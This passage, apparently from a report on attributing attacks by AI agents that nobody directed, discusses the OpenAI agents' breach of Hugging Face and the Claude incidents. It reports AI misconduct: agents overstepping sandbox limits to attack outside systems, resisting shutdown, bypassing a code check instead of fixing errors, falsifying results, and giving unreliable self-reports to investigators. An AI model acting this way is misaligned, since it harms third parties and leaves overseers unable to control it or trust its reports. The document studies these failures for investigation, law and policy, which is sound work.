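The reminder lost much of its effect after only three turns, which suggests that a model's own recent actions can lead it to continue. A safety instruction given only at the start of a long task might therefore have little effect hours later.

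The re-runs undermine July's most reassuring finding, that the unreleased research model stopped when it recognised a real company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs from that point. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its choices were strongly linked, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

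The research model also gave up when told it could. The test environment had automatically shut down the model's target after 24 hours. When researchers re-ran the model with an instruction that it could end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of finding the target gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, and tried seven more times later, but a configuration error prevented it. An AI seeking lasting access would have had less reason to quit. These results favour overreach over power-seeking, at least for those two models.

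By contrast, Opus 4.7's reasoning described the target as a real company but treated it as part of the exercise. The model's behavior therefore hardly changed when the company was made to look more real, but changed a great deal when the lack of permission was made clear. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs of each version. If there were 48, the zero in the last row is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

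Researchers can also change how a model is trained. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included exercises that rewarded the model for giving up when it met a legitimate obstacle. It released the version without these exercises, partly because employees found it more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale (lower is better), compared with 4.1 for the released model. Training probably contributed to the behaviour, but Anthropic found no single root cause.

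The September explanation is much better supported than the one it replaced, but it comes from the company that made the models, and AI graders classified most of the results. Anthropic has not studied the fourth incident in the same depth.

### When clearer instructions weaken a sinister reading

*Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Palisade Research, 2025) described models that appeared to resist being switched off. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they received a warning that asking for the next one would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown program, sometimes even when instructed to allow the shutdown.

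In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar test for the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Without advance warning, the model asked for the next problem immediately in 7% of runs. When the researchers told it in the instructions that a shutdown might come and that it should comply, the figure rose to 84%. It reached 100% when they told it that shutting down took priority over the maths, and stayed there when they added that they would wipe the model and replace it with a newer one.

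The 7% makes the model look more disobedient than it was, because the researchers counted any other action as non-compliance, including handing in answers early. When they asked for the shutdown after the model had finished its problems, it complied every time. One would expect this if the model was trying to complete its task, but not if it wanted to survive for its own sake. By the arithmetic above, 1,000 clean runs are still consistent with a true rate of about 0.3%.

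Palisade's follow-up found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. The DeepMind researchers tried Palisade's wording in their test and found it less effective than their own. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Palisade's 2026 paper, reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. It confirms that wording matters, and it found that models were less likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. The two sides largely agree that unfinished tasks explain much of the resistance.

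People disagree more about how reassuring this is. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that a model may still work out that staying switched on helps it finish its task, but give more weight to an explicit order. Nobody can write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. This is a good reason to worry about models overreaching in pursuit of a task, but the experiments still make it much less likely that these models valued survival for its own sake.

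An unmistakable message stopped the behaviour of both Gemini and Mythos 5. The main difference is what was unclear beforehand. Gemini had no clear way to rank two conflicting orders, whereas Mythos 5 kept going even though it had reasoned that it might be attacking strangers.

### Questioning the model

Investigators can also stop a replay and insert a question. The answer can change completely depending on when they ask. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers when questioned soon after it decided to upload its package. By the time it published the package, that figure was close to zero, so an interview held only at the end would have made the attack look like an honest mistake.

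Mythos 5 admitted possible harm more often when researchers described its answer as a private note that no operator would read (27% of answers) than when they asked an ordinary question (13%). When it admitted some risk and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. These contradictions show that at least some of its answers were unreliable, but not that it was deliberately lying.

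Confessions can be misleading as well. In 75% of its answers, Opus 4.7 initially said it had permission to attack the company. Researchers then asked who had given permission and whether it covered a real company's working systems, and the model conceded every time that the permission did not cover them. It may have recognised its mistake or followed a leading question. Investigators could check by asking the same questions in a replay where permission had been given, and counting the false confessions.

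*Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful* gives some reason to think that questioning a suspect model might help. Researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers or insecure code, which made them behave badly more generally, then retrained them to behave well. The models rated themselves as more harmful when their output was more harmful, with correlations between 0.79 and 0.90. The researchers could not tell whether the models were detecting something about themselves or had only learned a matching self-description. These models also had not been trained to hide anything. Other researchers have trained models to behave in a particular way and deny it when asked, so a denial is weak evidence of innocence.

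It may work better to ask the model a less direct question, such as what someone in its position should do. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes how the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small change to some code, but a checking program blocked the change because the code already contained many errors. In 13% of runs, the model got around the check instead of fixing the errors. When asked separately what someone in that position should do, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it had probably not misunderstood the task. It also got around the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests something like laziness.

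The researchers then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It was no more likely to limit the review after taking the shortcut than after doing the job properly. That is some evidence against deliberate deception, but the model might have recognised the test or failed to understand how to hide its work. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, could not settle whether the model believed it was defying its user. The paper's standard of proof is agreement between different kinds of experiment, because nobody has an independent record of a model's motives.

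### Examining the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity is a set of long lists of numbers, which researchers have to translate before they can look for a motive. Anthropic used one tool that turns this activity into a short written description, and another that measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a particular word.

In Mythos 5's transcript, 234 actions came with reasoning that explicitly called the environment simulated. In 44 of these cases (19%), the first tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The second tool found activity associated with words such as "perhaps" and "probably" at 11.6% of the positions it checked in such passages, compared with 8.2% in similar text. The model may have had doubts that it did not write down, but the difference in the second tool's results is small, and the first tool's descriptions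 are sometimes invented.

Evidence of rationalisation was weaker still. Of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 called its actions harmless, 103 (4%) repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only summarise the text. For the research model, Anthropic found the signal in 10 of the 210 answers that justified continuing and no reliable sign of it in those in which the model agreed to stop. This makes the signal slightly more credible, but ten answers are too few to prove much.

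Even a reliable reading of the internal signals would not establish whether the model acted intentionally. It might show that information about the real internet was present inside the model, but not that this information affected the model's choice. To test that, researchers would have to alter the internal signal and see whether the behaviour changed.

Investigators might also compare a suspect model with an earlier version of itself. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two ways to do this. One isolates the main pattern in how training changed the weights. The other exaggerates differences between the two versions' outputs to make a hidden behaviour easier to see. Such comparisons could help show when a dangerous tendency arose. But the researchers tested the first method on deliberately implanted behaviours, and a real investigation may involve a tendency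 that built up over many stages of training, or no such tendency.

Anthropic says it trusts the model's written reasoning and answers most because researchers have more experience interpreting them, which is surprising after the events of July. The re-runs seem to be better evidence of whether a belief caused an attack, since they show what happens when the belief changes and don't depend on the model's honesty. Written reasoning can also mislead another AI. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

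### When the re-run differs from the attack

A model that recognises a test may behave differently. The simplest re-run, which gives the model exactly the same text as before, largely avoids this problem because it adds no new clue that anyone is watching. The risk arises mainly when investigators edit that text or continue it with simulated replies.

Aditya and Gerson distinguish a model that notices an artificial setting from one that works out what the test is measuring and adjusts its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 sometimes noticed the setting, but it blew the whistle at nearly the same rate whether or not it did. Gemini models have recognised a test for bad behaviour and then misbehaved because they thought the test called for it. So recognition can make a model look either better or worse than it is. In a separate post about its simulated tests, Anthropic warns that a model's silence about a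 test is far from enough to show that it didn't recognise one.

The problem is especially awkward for the Claude incidents, because the dispute is about what the models would do if they thought the internet was real. Anthropic built a simulated version of the PyPI scenario and found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, which this time was correct. The results suggest the newer models are safer, but they can't show how often any of these models would harm people it believed were real.

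A group of agents is harder to re-run than a single agent. Investigators could replay one agent from the Hugging Face attack with the other agents' messages fixed. They would learn how it would respond to that conversation, but not whether the group would organise itself again, because the other agents could not react to anything new. Testing that would require a whole new group for each repeat, and 50 repeats could mean running tens of thousands of agents.

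Anthropic tried a much simpler version, testing one model at a time with a message board where other agents had supposedly left instructions for attacking a simulated Hugging Face. None of the eight ordinary models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This supports the idea that rewarding cheating in training can lead to such attacks, but it does not show that this happened at OpenAI, whose models and training are different.

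The best test would use the unreleased OpenAI model that powered nearly all the agents in July. According to flyingpenguin's *METR DFIR Role*, a blog post critical of the investigation, OpenAI has withheld that model from METR and from its own researchers. Nobody can re-run, question or inspect it until OpenAI allows access, though keeping a dangerous model out of ordinary use is sensible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, is a poor substitute because two models can respond very differently to the same situation. Investigators could still run these experiments later in a sealed environment if OpenAI has kept the weights and the agents' records, but deleting the weights would make the experiments permanently impossible.

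## Starting probabilities and the costs of being wrong

Two investigators can agree on what every piece of evidence means and still disagree about the cause of an attack, because one thinks AI attacks that no human directed are extremely rare and the other thinks they are only uncommon. This difference matters most after a failed attack, when there is little evidence to outweigh their starting views. How sure they need to be depends on what they plan to do, since saving logs takes far less certainty than accusing a government.

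### Why investigators start with an ordinary cause

Crime, espionage and faults are common, so it is reasonable to suspect them first. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 31,000 security incidents from the year to October 2025, including over 22,000 confirmed data breaches. Outsiders were behind 88% of the breaches, and most of them were organised criminals. State-linked hackers appeared in about 15% of the breaches, and errors accounted for 8%.

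Faults are a more likely explanation when a service simply stops working. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025), a yearly review by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, shows that system failures have long been the most common cause of the major incidents it covers, and malicious acts a minor one.

The mix also depends on who counts the incidents and when. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave specialist help with 92 potentially serious incidents between April and June 2026. NCSC's *Quarter Two Cyber Security Insights 2026* (2026) links 37% of them to criminals and 23% to states, and leaves 40% unattributed for lack of evidence. For the previous three months, NCSC's *Quarter One Cyber Security Insights* (2026) links 52% to criminals and 17% to states, and leaves 31% unattributed. In Britain, foreign governments are now behind most of the roughly four nationally significant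 incidents a week, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). An investigator should therefore start from figures for similar victims and attacks, where they exist.

Such counts could easily miss an attack by an AI that nobody directed. Verizon sorts attackers into outsiders, insiders and business partners. The outsiders include "Mother Nature" and random chance, but Verizon has no separate category for an undirected AI. The absence of such attacks from these statistics is therefore only weak evidence that there were none.

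Until recently, though, hardly anyone had documented such an attack elsewhere either. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 22 reports of AI agents that exceeded their operators' limits or tried to. Only three became public in 2025. Two were experiments whose effects stayed inside a sandbox, and in the third an agent deleted a production database. None of the three involved an attack on an outside organisation.

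### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Seventeen of the 22 incidents became public between July and September 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face. Investigators can no longer treat an undirected attack as only a theoretical possibility, but they still can't tell how common such attacks are. The ratio of the 22 reports to Verizon's 31,000 incidents, about 1 to 1,400, is a very poor estimate of the odds, because Verizon counts harm to victims over a year, while the 22 are published reports, mostly about tests, from a period of nearly 21 months.

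The main problem is a missing denominator, the total number of attempts from which the known incidents came. Bouke splits the chance that an agent oversteps its limits on a given attempt into two parts:

chance of overstepping = chance that the agent tries × chance that the environment lets it succeed

The incident reports leave out how many times the agent had already tried and how often something had blocked it. Attempts can far outnumber successes. In one experiment that Bouke cites, an AI model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs but succeeded in only three. Anyone who heard only about the successes would have missed 20 of those 23 runs.

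Failed attacks are especially likely to go uncounted. Twenty of the 22 incidents had effects beyond the agents' permitted limits, and the other two were the sandbox experiments. The list does not include the failed probes of US and Canadian government websites, which outside researchers discovered. In 19 of the 22 cases, a supposedly isolated environment had an open route to the outside. As developers close these routes, more attempts will presumably fail, so a list like this could shrink even if agents tried just as often.

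Selective disclosure makes the list still less representative. Bouke included an incident only if there was a first-hand account, such as a report from the developer, the tester or a government. An attack that the developer never noticed or chose not to disclose would usually be missing. Only one listed incident happened in ordinary use, which may mean that agents misbehave mostly in tests, but developers also watch tests more closely than customers' work. The list also omits at least one published case, ROME's cryptocurrency mining. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026), a separate tracker, also relies on reported incidents, so the total number of incidents can't be worked out from it either.

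Anthropic found four serious incidents in a search of about 481 million transcripts, or roughly one in 120 million. That rate measures how often a developer's agents attack somebody, but a victim needs to know what share of attacks like the one it suffered come from undirected agents. If agents run billions of times, even very rare misbehaviour could account for a noticeable share.

The starting estimate should also depend on the circumstances. Using OpenAI's figures, Bouke calculates that ExploitGym tasks no model had solved were 47 times as likely to come up on the agents' message board as tasks that some model had solved. Participation also rose with the agents' reasoning setting, from about zero at the three lowest settings to about 7% at the highest. These figures come from one incident and measure coordination rather than attacks. Still, an investigator who learns that a developer was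 running a nearly impossible hacking test that day has good reason to start with a higher estimate.

No takeover attempts have been recorded so far, so the explanation that an AI was seeking lasting power should start with a lower probability than the explanation that it overreached to finish a task. How much lower is hard to say, because the 22 incidents are not a random sample. Even if they were, finding no takeover attempts among them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true share of up to about 13%.

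### Combining the starting estimate with evidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change a starting estimate. The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that an explanation is true with the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

This example uses invented numbers. A defender blocks an attack on a public statistics website and starts with odds of 1 to 200, or about 0.5%, that it was undirected. Those odds would be roughly right for New Zealand if one of the 169 serious incidents its NCSC handled in the first half of 2026 had been undirected, though there is no evidence that any was.

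The defender then finds that the requests match a question in a public test of AI agents. The defender judges this to be 30 times as probable if the attack was undirected as if it was not. The attacker also switched to a new method within seconds of each block, which the defender judges to be five times as probable. Together, the findings change the odds as follows:

1/200 × 30 × 5 = 150/200

The probability of an undirected attack is 150 ÷ (150 + 200), or about 43%, which is still slightly less likely than not. An investigator who forgot the starting odds would have taken the same evidence to mean odds of 150 to 1 in favour, a probability above 99%.

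The ratio for the fast switching is fairly low because people who order attacks also use AI. Verizon analysed data on 793 users whom Anthropic took action against between March 2025 and February 2026 for using its models in malicious hacking. As this kind of misuse becomes more common, signs that an AI carried out an attack become weaker evidence that no person directed it.

Next, a developer searches its logs and finds a transcript with the same commands at the same times, from an agent whose prompts gave it an unrelated task. Coincidence is almost impossible, but some prompts might be missing, or a stranger might have hidden instructions in a web page that the agent read. If 1% of attacks with other explanations would leave a record like this, the likelihood ratio is at most 100, and a ratio of 100 would bring the odds to 75 to 1, a probability of about 99%.

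The same evidence gives very different results from different starting odds:

| Starting odds | Starting probability | After the first two findings | After the log match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 4.8% | 88% | 99.9% |
| 1 to 200 | 0.5% | 43% | 99% |
| 1 to 2,000 | 0.05% | 7% | 88% |
| 1 to 20,000 | 0.005% | 0.7% | 43% |

Two people who start with odds of 1 to 200 and 1 to 2,000 will disagree sharply after the first two findings, but both will think an undirected attack is likely after the log match. Access to a developer's logs can therefore do more to settle a dispute than arguing more about the starting odds.

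Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that under either explanation, seeing one clue would not change how likely the others are. For example, the defender might record that the attacker adapted within seconds, sent hundreds of requests a minute and never took a break. All three follow from the attacker being an AI agent, so after the first, the other two add very little. Counting each of those two as a separate ratio of five would raise the probability from 43% to 95%.

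To avoid this, the defender should ask how much more probable each new clue is under one explanation than the other, given everything already known. The match with a test question already suggests that an AI was at work, so the ratio for the fast switching may be only 1.5, which would make the probability about 18%. Similarly, ten news reports that all rely on one company's statement should count as one piece of evidence.

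### How sure to be before acting

Whether 43% is enough to justify an action depends on the costs of two mistakes. A false alarm means acting when the attack had some other cause, and a miss means failing to act when it was undirected. If p is the probability of an undirected attack, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of a false alarm, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Acting is therefore better when

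p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The costs below are also invented, and a real organisation would need to estimate its own. For the last action, p is the probability that the state ordered the attack.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm compared with a miss | Probability needed | When the example reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving logs | 1 to 999 | 0.1% | At the start (0.5%) |
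| Warning other developers | 1 to 9 | 10% | After the match with a test question (13%) |
| Suspending a model | 1 to 1 | 50% | After the log match (99%) |
| Accusing a state | 99 to 1 | 99% | Never |

Storing logs is cheap, and deleted ones may be impossible to recover. The Australian health data portal was breached on 18 June 2026. Bouke notes that OpenAI detected the breach only on 11 August and that it became public on 24 September, 98 days after it happened. By then, another organisation that deleted its logs after 90 days could no longer check whether the same agent had visited it on 18 June.

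A private warning to other developers takes some of their staff time but might prevent a similar attack. A public warning would need a higher probability that a misaligned AI was responsible, because a mistaken one could damage a company's reputation or cause panic.

The probability needed to justify suspending a model depends heavily on how people are using it. Withdrawing a product that millions of people rely on could do real harm, while pausing an internal test may delay work by only a few hours. If a false alarm about the test did one-nineteenth as much harm as a miss, a probability above 5% would justify the pause. OpenAI's new rule of pausing an activity unless its responders can quickly rule out a serious alert implies a similarly low threshold. The developer also needs to know which model to suspend. If the 43% were split evenly between two companies' models, each would have a probability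 of only about 21%.

A false accusation against a state could start a conflict, while waiting for better evidence usually does much less harm. In the example, a 43% chance of an undirected attack leaves at most 57% for all other explanations combined, so the probability that any one state was responsible is far below the 99% needed to accuse it.

The rule compares acting now with never acting, so it leaves out the option of waiting. If the attack has stopped and the developer can search its logs by tomorrow, it may be better to wait a day. The cost of a miss is also hard to estimate after a failed attack. The attack may have done no damage, so the cost depends mostly on what the same model might do next time.

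### RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercise

A government in a crisis may have to choose between several responses that could each be disastrous if it has misidentified the attacker. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise on this problem at RAND, an American research organisation. RAND ran the "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

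In each two-hour session, participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to advise the president on how to respond. Current or former US officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The mix ranged from 11 officials and no analysts in one session to one official and 11 analysts in another.

In the first part, a massive cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack. The agents, whose motives were unknown, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories.

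While the attacker was unknown, participants favoured very different responses depending on whom they suspected:

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI spreading |

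The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so preparing for one explanation would have ruled out the best response to another. Participants also said they would act more aggressively if they were uncertain about further attacks. This is dangerous because officials who know less about an attack are more likely to respond forcefully to the wrong attacker.

Participants also looked for "no-regret" actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They wanted the government to be able to identify an AI agent's origin or owner quickly and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. In every session, they wanted a back channel to China set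 up before any crisis.

The exercise is good evidence that attribution can change what officials want to do, but weaker evidence of what they would actually do. Smith and colleagues do not report how many participants favoured each response, and RAND had built the scenario around a loss of control over AI. Participants also learned the correct attribution after a fictional week, whereas the United States took more than two years to charge anyone over the Winter Olympics attack.

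### False alarms and false reassurance

When investigators are looking for something rare, even a good screening method produces mostly false alarms. If defenders blocked 20,100 attacks in a year, 100 of them undirected, a method that detected 90% of the undirected attacks and wrongly flagged 5% of the others would produce 90 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones. Staff who dismissed every alarm would be right 92% of the time, so they might reasonably stop checking, and the 90 real cases would go uninvestigated.

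False alarms can weaken public warnings in the same way. Some social media users suspected AI in the November 2026 outages with little evidence. After several mistaken official announcements of a rogue AI, governments might ignore a correct one. A false alarm can also help a criminal, because investigators who believe nobody ordered an attack have no reason to look for the person who did.

Always settling on an ordinary explanation is dangerous because the mistakes distort the statistics that later investigators use. Suppose that ten out of 210 attacks are undirected, so the true odds are 1 to 20, but investigators recognise only one of the ten and record the other 209 attacks as ordinary. The next investigator will start from odds of about 1 to 200 and, with the two findings from the earlier example, will put the probability that an attack was undirected at 43% instead of 88%. Investigators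 will then be more likely to record the next undirected attack as ordinary too, which will make the records even more misleading.

Ordinary explanations are also easy to find. OpenAI's staff may have accepted one in June 2026, when they let a hacking test continue despite an alert.

When a response is private and takes little effort, missing an attack that no human directed seems worse than a false alarm, which uses only some storage and a few phone calls. For public claims that an AI attacked on its own, and especially for accusations against a state, a false alarm is the greater danger because a correction may come too late to undo the damage.

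Investigators can reduce both dangers by recording a probability and leaving doubtful cases open. New Zealand's NCSC already leaves many serious incidents unattributed, including about 37 from the second quarter of 2026. Most were probably ordinary crime or espionage. The centre could compare these unattributed incidents with those that AI developers later disclose. Any matches would be a first step towards measuring the true starting odds, because the centre knows how many serious incidents it handled in total.

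## What evidence convinces engineers, regulators and the public

An investigator who is 99% sure that no human directed an attack still has to persuade other people. Engineers want to see how the attack worked and reproduce it. Regulators and courts want preserved evidence, a law that covers the act, and a person or company to hold responsible. Most members of the public can't check the technical evidence, so their view depends largely on whom they trust and whether the AI's supposed motive makes sense to them.

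### What engineers ask for

Security engineers mainly want to know how the agents got out. After OpenAI's first statement in July 2026, they had to infer much of this from what the company chose to mention. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI security at Meta. Saxe thought OpenAI should probably have cut the test off from other networks completely, but admitted not knowing how the company had set it up and asked for more technical detail. OpenAI also announced new monitoring that judges an agent's whole sequence of actions, which suggested to Stephen Casper of Harvard that the company had not had such monitoring before.

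AI safety researchers also want to know why the model used the opening, which is harder to demonstrate than a software flaw. OpenAI and the outside investigators agreed on seven questions for the August investigation, but Wijk and colleagues list three important subjects that the questions left out: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. Another developer would need those answers to judge whether its own models might do the same.

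Raw logs let engineers check an explanation. Wijk and colleagues had unredacted transcripts, although most were missing some activity and AI agents did much of the reading. Their report includes only excerpts, some paraphrased, and OpenAI removed certain details, such as the number of container resets. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. That assurance is useful, but engineers who have only the report can't verify it.

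A victim of a failed attack can usually publish only the requests it received. If those requests match a public test of AI agents, the match could persuade an engineer that an agent sent them, but it probably wouldn't show why the agent turned to hacking.

### Why courts look for a person's intent

*AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that a person who had done what OpenAI's agents did would have committed a felony. That is probably right, but a court cannot convict an AI, and it is not clear that any person committed the crime. Just Security, a law and policy website, explains that most ordinary US criminal statutes require the accused to have acted "knowingly", which means they knew the facts that made the act criminal, even if they did not realise it was illegal. Nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew its agents were inside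 Hugging Face during the attack.

Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and how the case differed from the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. The main difference is that Morris designed the worm to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox.

In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest a possible way round this. They point to a clause covering anyone who intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation and, as a result, "recklessly causes damage". They argue that switching off a hacking model's safeguards while leaving it a link to the outside world could be reckless. But recklessness in that clause applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to show that the access was intentional.

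The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not solve this problem. In one, a judge allowed a claim against Porsche over a software update that unintentionally damaged a car, but the company had sent the update on purpose. No court has yet decided how the law applies when an advanced AI model breaks into a system without being told to.

A prosecutor might also argue that a company deliberately avoided learning what its agents were doing. Alston & Bird note that courts can treat this "willful blindness" as knowledge. OpenAI's staff found agents in control of an internal server on 5 July and restarted hacking tests two days later, which may have been careless. Willful blindness would require more, such as staff suspecting that the agents would attack other companies and choosing not to check.

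In a criminal case, the staff's messages and approvals might be more important evidence than the AI agents' transcripts. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced a safeguard and who agreed, because a documented risk assessment can help defend against a charge of recklessness. The same document would help the prosecution if it showed that managers had ignored a warning about the danger.

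Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offence in Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to gain unauthorised access. The law firm sees a possible gap where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that then breaks into other people's computers.

Civil courts may be easier to convince. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, over an agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the judge who granted a preliminary injunction focused largely on the claim that access had continued after Amazon withdrew permission, not on whether a person had directed each visit. The injunction is on hold during an appeal. A California law also generally stops civil defendants from escaping liability solely because an AI acted autonomously.

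*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the Hugging Face attack. The group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".

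A failed attack leaves fewer grounds for a court case, because the recklessness clause requires damage and a private claim under the same federal law requires damage or loss. A company that blocked an attack might have no loss to claim except the cost of its investigation.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, asked senators to think about imposing strict liability where an AI agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. A company would then be responsible without proof of fault, so nobody would need to prove intent. Investigators would still have to show whose agent had acted, and the rule would not cover an attack that failed before causing such harm.

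### How the public assigns responsibility

People who can't examine the logs judge an attack by the account they hear of who did what. In March 2026, four months before the Hugging Face attack, Carro and Lagnado published *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, which tested how changes to such an account affect people's judgements.

Participants in five online studies, all in the UK or the US with English as their first language, each read a story in which hacking at a fictional bank caused financial losses. In most versions an AI did the hacking after talking to a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated the AI and Brown separately, from 0 to 100, on how far each had caused the outcome, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen it. They also judged how likely the outcome would have been without the AI, and how likely without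 Brown.

In the first study, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided by itself to hack the bank. They gave the AI an average of 80 for causing the losses and Brown 42. For the second study, the researchers recruited 159 people and gave each of them one of three versions:

| What Brown did | What the AI decided | AI's rating as a cause | Brown's rating as a cause |
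|---|---|---|---|
| Told the AI to get money by breaking into the bank's accounts | Only how to carry out the order | 62 | 82 |
| Asked the AI for money | To hack the bank | 80 | 51 |
| Told the AI that he wanted money for a political campaign | To seek power, and to hack the bank to pay for it | 78 | 48 |

These stories correspond to misuse, overreach and power-seeking. Brown's rating was 31 points higher when he ordered the hacking than when he only asked for money, so publishing an agent's instructions could substantially change whom people hold responsible. The AI's rating, however, was almost the same for overreach and power-seeking. Safety researchers care a lot about that difference, but it may not affect how much responsibility the public assigns to the AI.

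The reported group sizes in the second study add up to 162, three more than the number of people recruited. The error is too small to explain gaps of 20 or 30 points.

People were also more willing to hold a human responsible than an AI for the same decision. The third study reversed the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and a person doing the hacking. When the AI had asked only for money, participants rated the person above 90 as a cause and the AI below 30. When the AI had ordered the hacking, they still rated the person higher.

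The fourth study added the company that developed the AI. When the company had skipped safety tests and Brown had asked only for money, participants rated the company and the AI about equally as causes, and Brown's rating fell. They rated the company about the same when it had run the tests, found the danger and released the AI anyway. A developer may therefore gain little public sympathy by saying it did not know what its model could do.

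In the fifth study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had asked only for money, his rating as a cause fell from 51 to 25, although his actions were the same. An account that divides an attack among a model, its harness and a faulty server might likewise make the people involved seem less responsible, even if it is accurate.

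The results suggest that people would hold both the AI and its developer responsible for an attack that nobody ordered. But the stories presented the AI's actions and motives as established facts, so the results show how people assign responsibility once they accept an explanation, not what evidence would convince them to accept it. The attack in the stories also succeeded, and the user and developer were separate, whereas OpenAI both developed and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

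### Whom the public believes

A company that explains its own AI's attack starts with little public trust. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that only 27% of US adults trust businesses to use AI responsibly. A confession can also serve the company's interests. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that OpenAI's apology also advertised its models' capabilities. This is a good reason to check OpenAI's claims about the models' skill, but it casts little doubt on the attack itself, which Hugging Face had recorded independently.

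Outside investigators are easier to trust if the company cannot control what they publish. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call the August report independent, because OpenAI could remove material from it and refuse to work with the investigators again. Wijk and colleagues disclosed OpenAI's right to remove non-public information. They took no payment, but they did the analysis with OpenAI's model, using roughly $400,000 of free credits. The objection is reasonable, although the report includes findings that OpenAI was unlikely to advertise, such as the falsified results in its agents' transcripts.

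The public also needs a motive it can understand. Some early coverage took one from films. In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport quotes the Associated Press joking that the director of *The Terminator* had warned us. "The agents were cheating on a test" is just as easy to understand and much closer to the evidence. An understandable motive can still be wrong, though, and companies sometimes have to correct their first account, as Anthropic did with its explanation of Claude's break-ins.

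### Did the agents "go rogue"?

People who accept the same account of the July attack still disagree about whether the agents "went rogue". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told Scientific American they had not, because the AI "was asked to do something, and it did it". Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* quotes another professor, Oli Buckley, who compared the agents to a dog sent to fetch a ball with the garden gate open. The dog will go to the park down the road if the easiest ball to find is there. On this view the failure was human, because OpenAI set poor limits on the task, relaxed its safeguards and underestimated its models.

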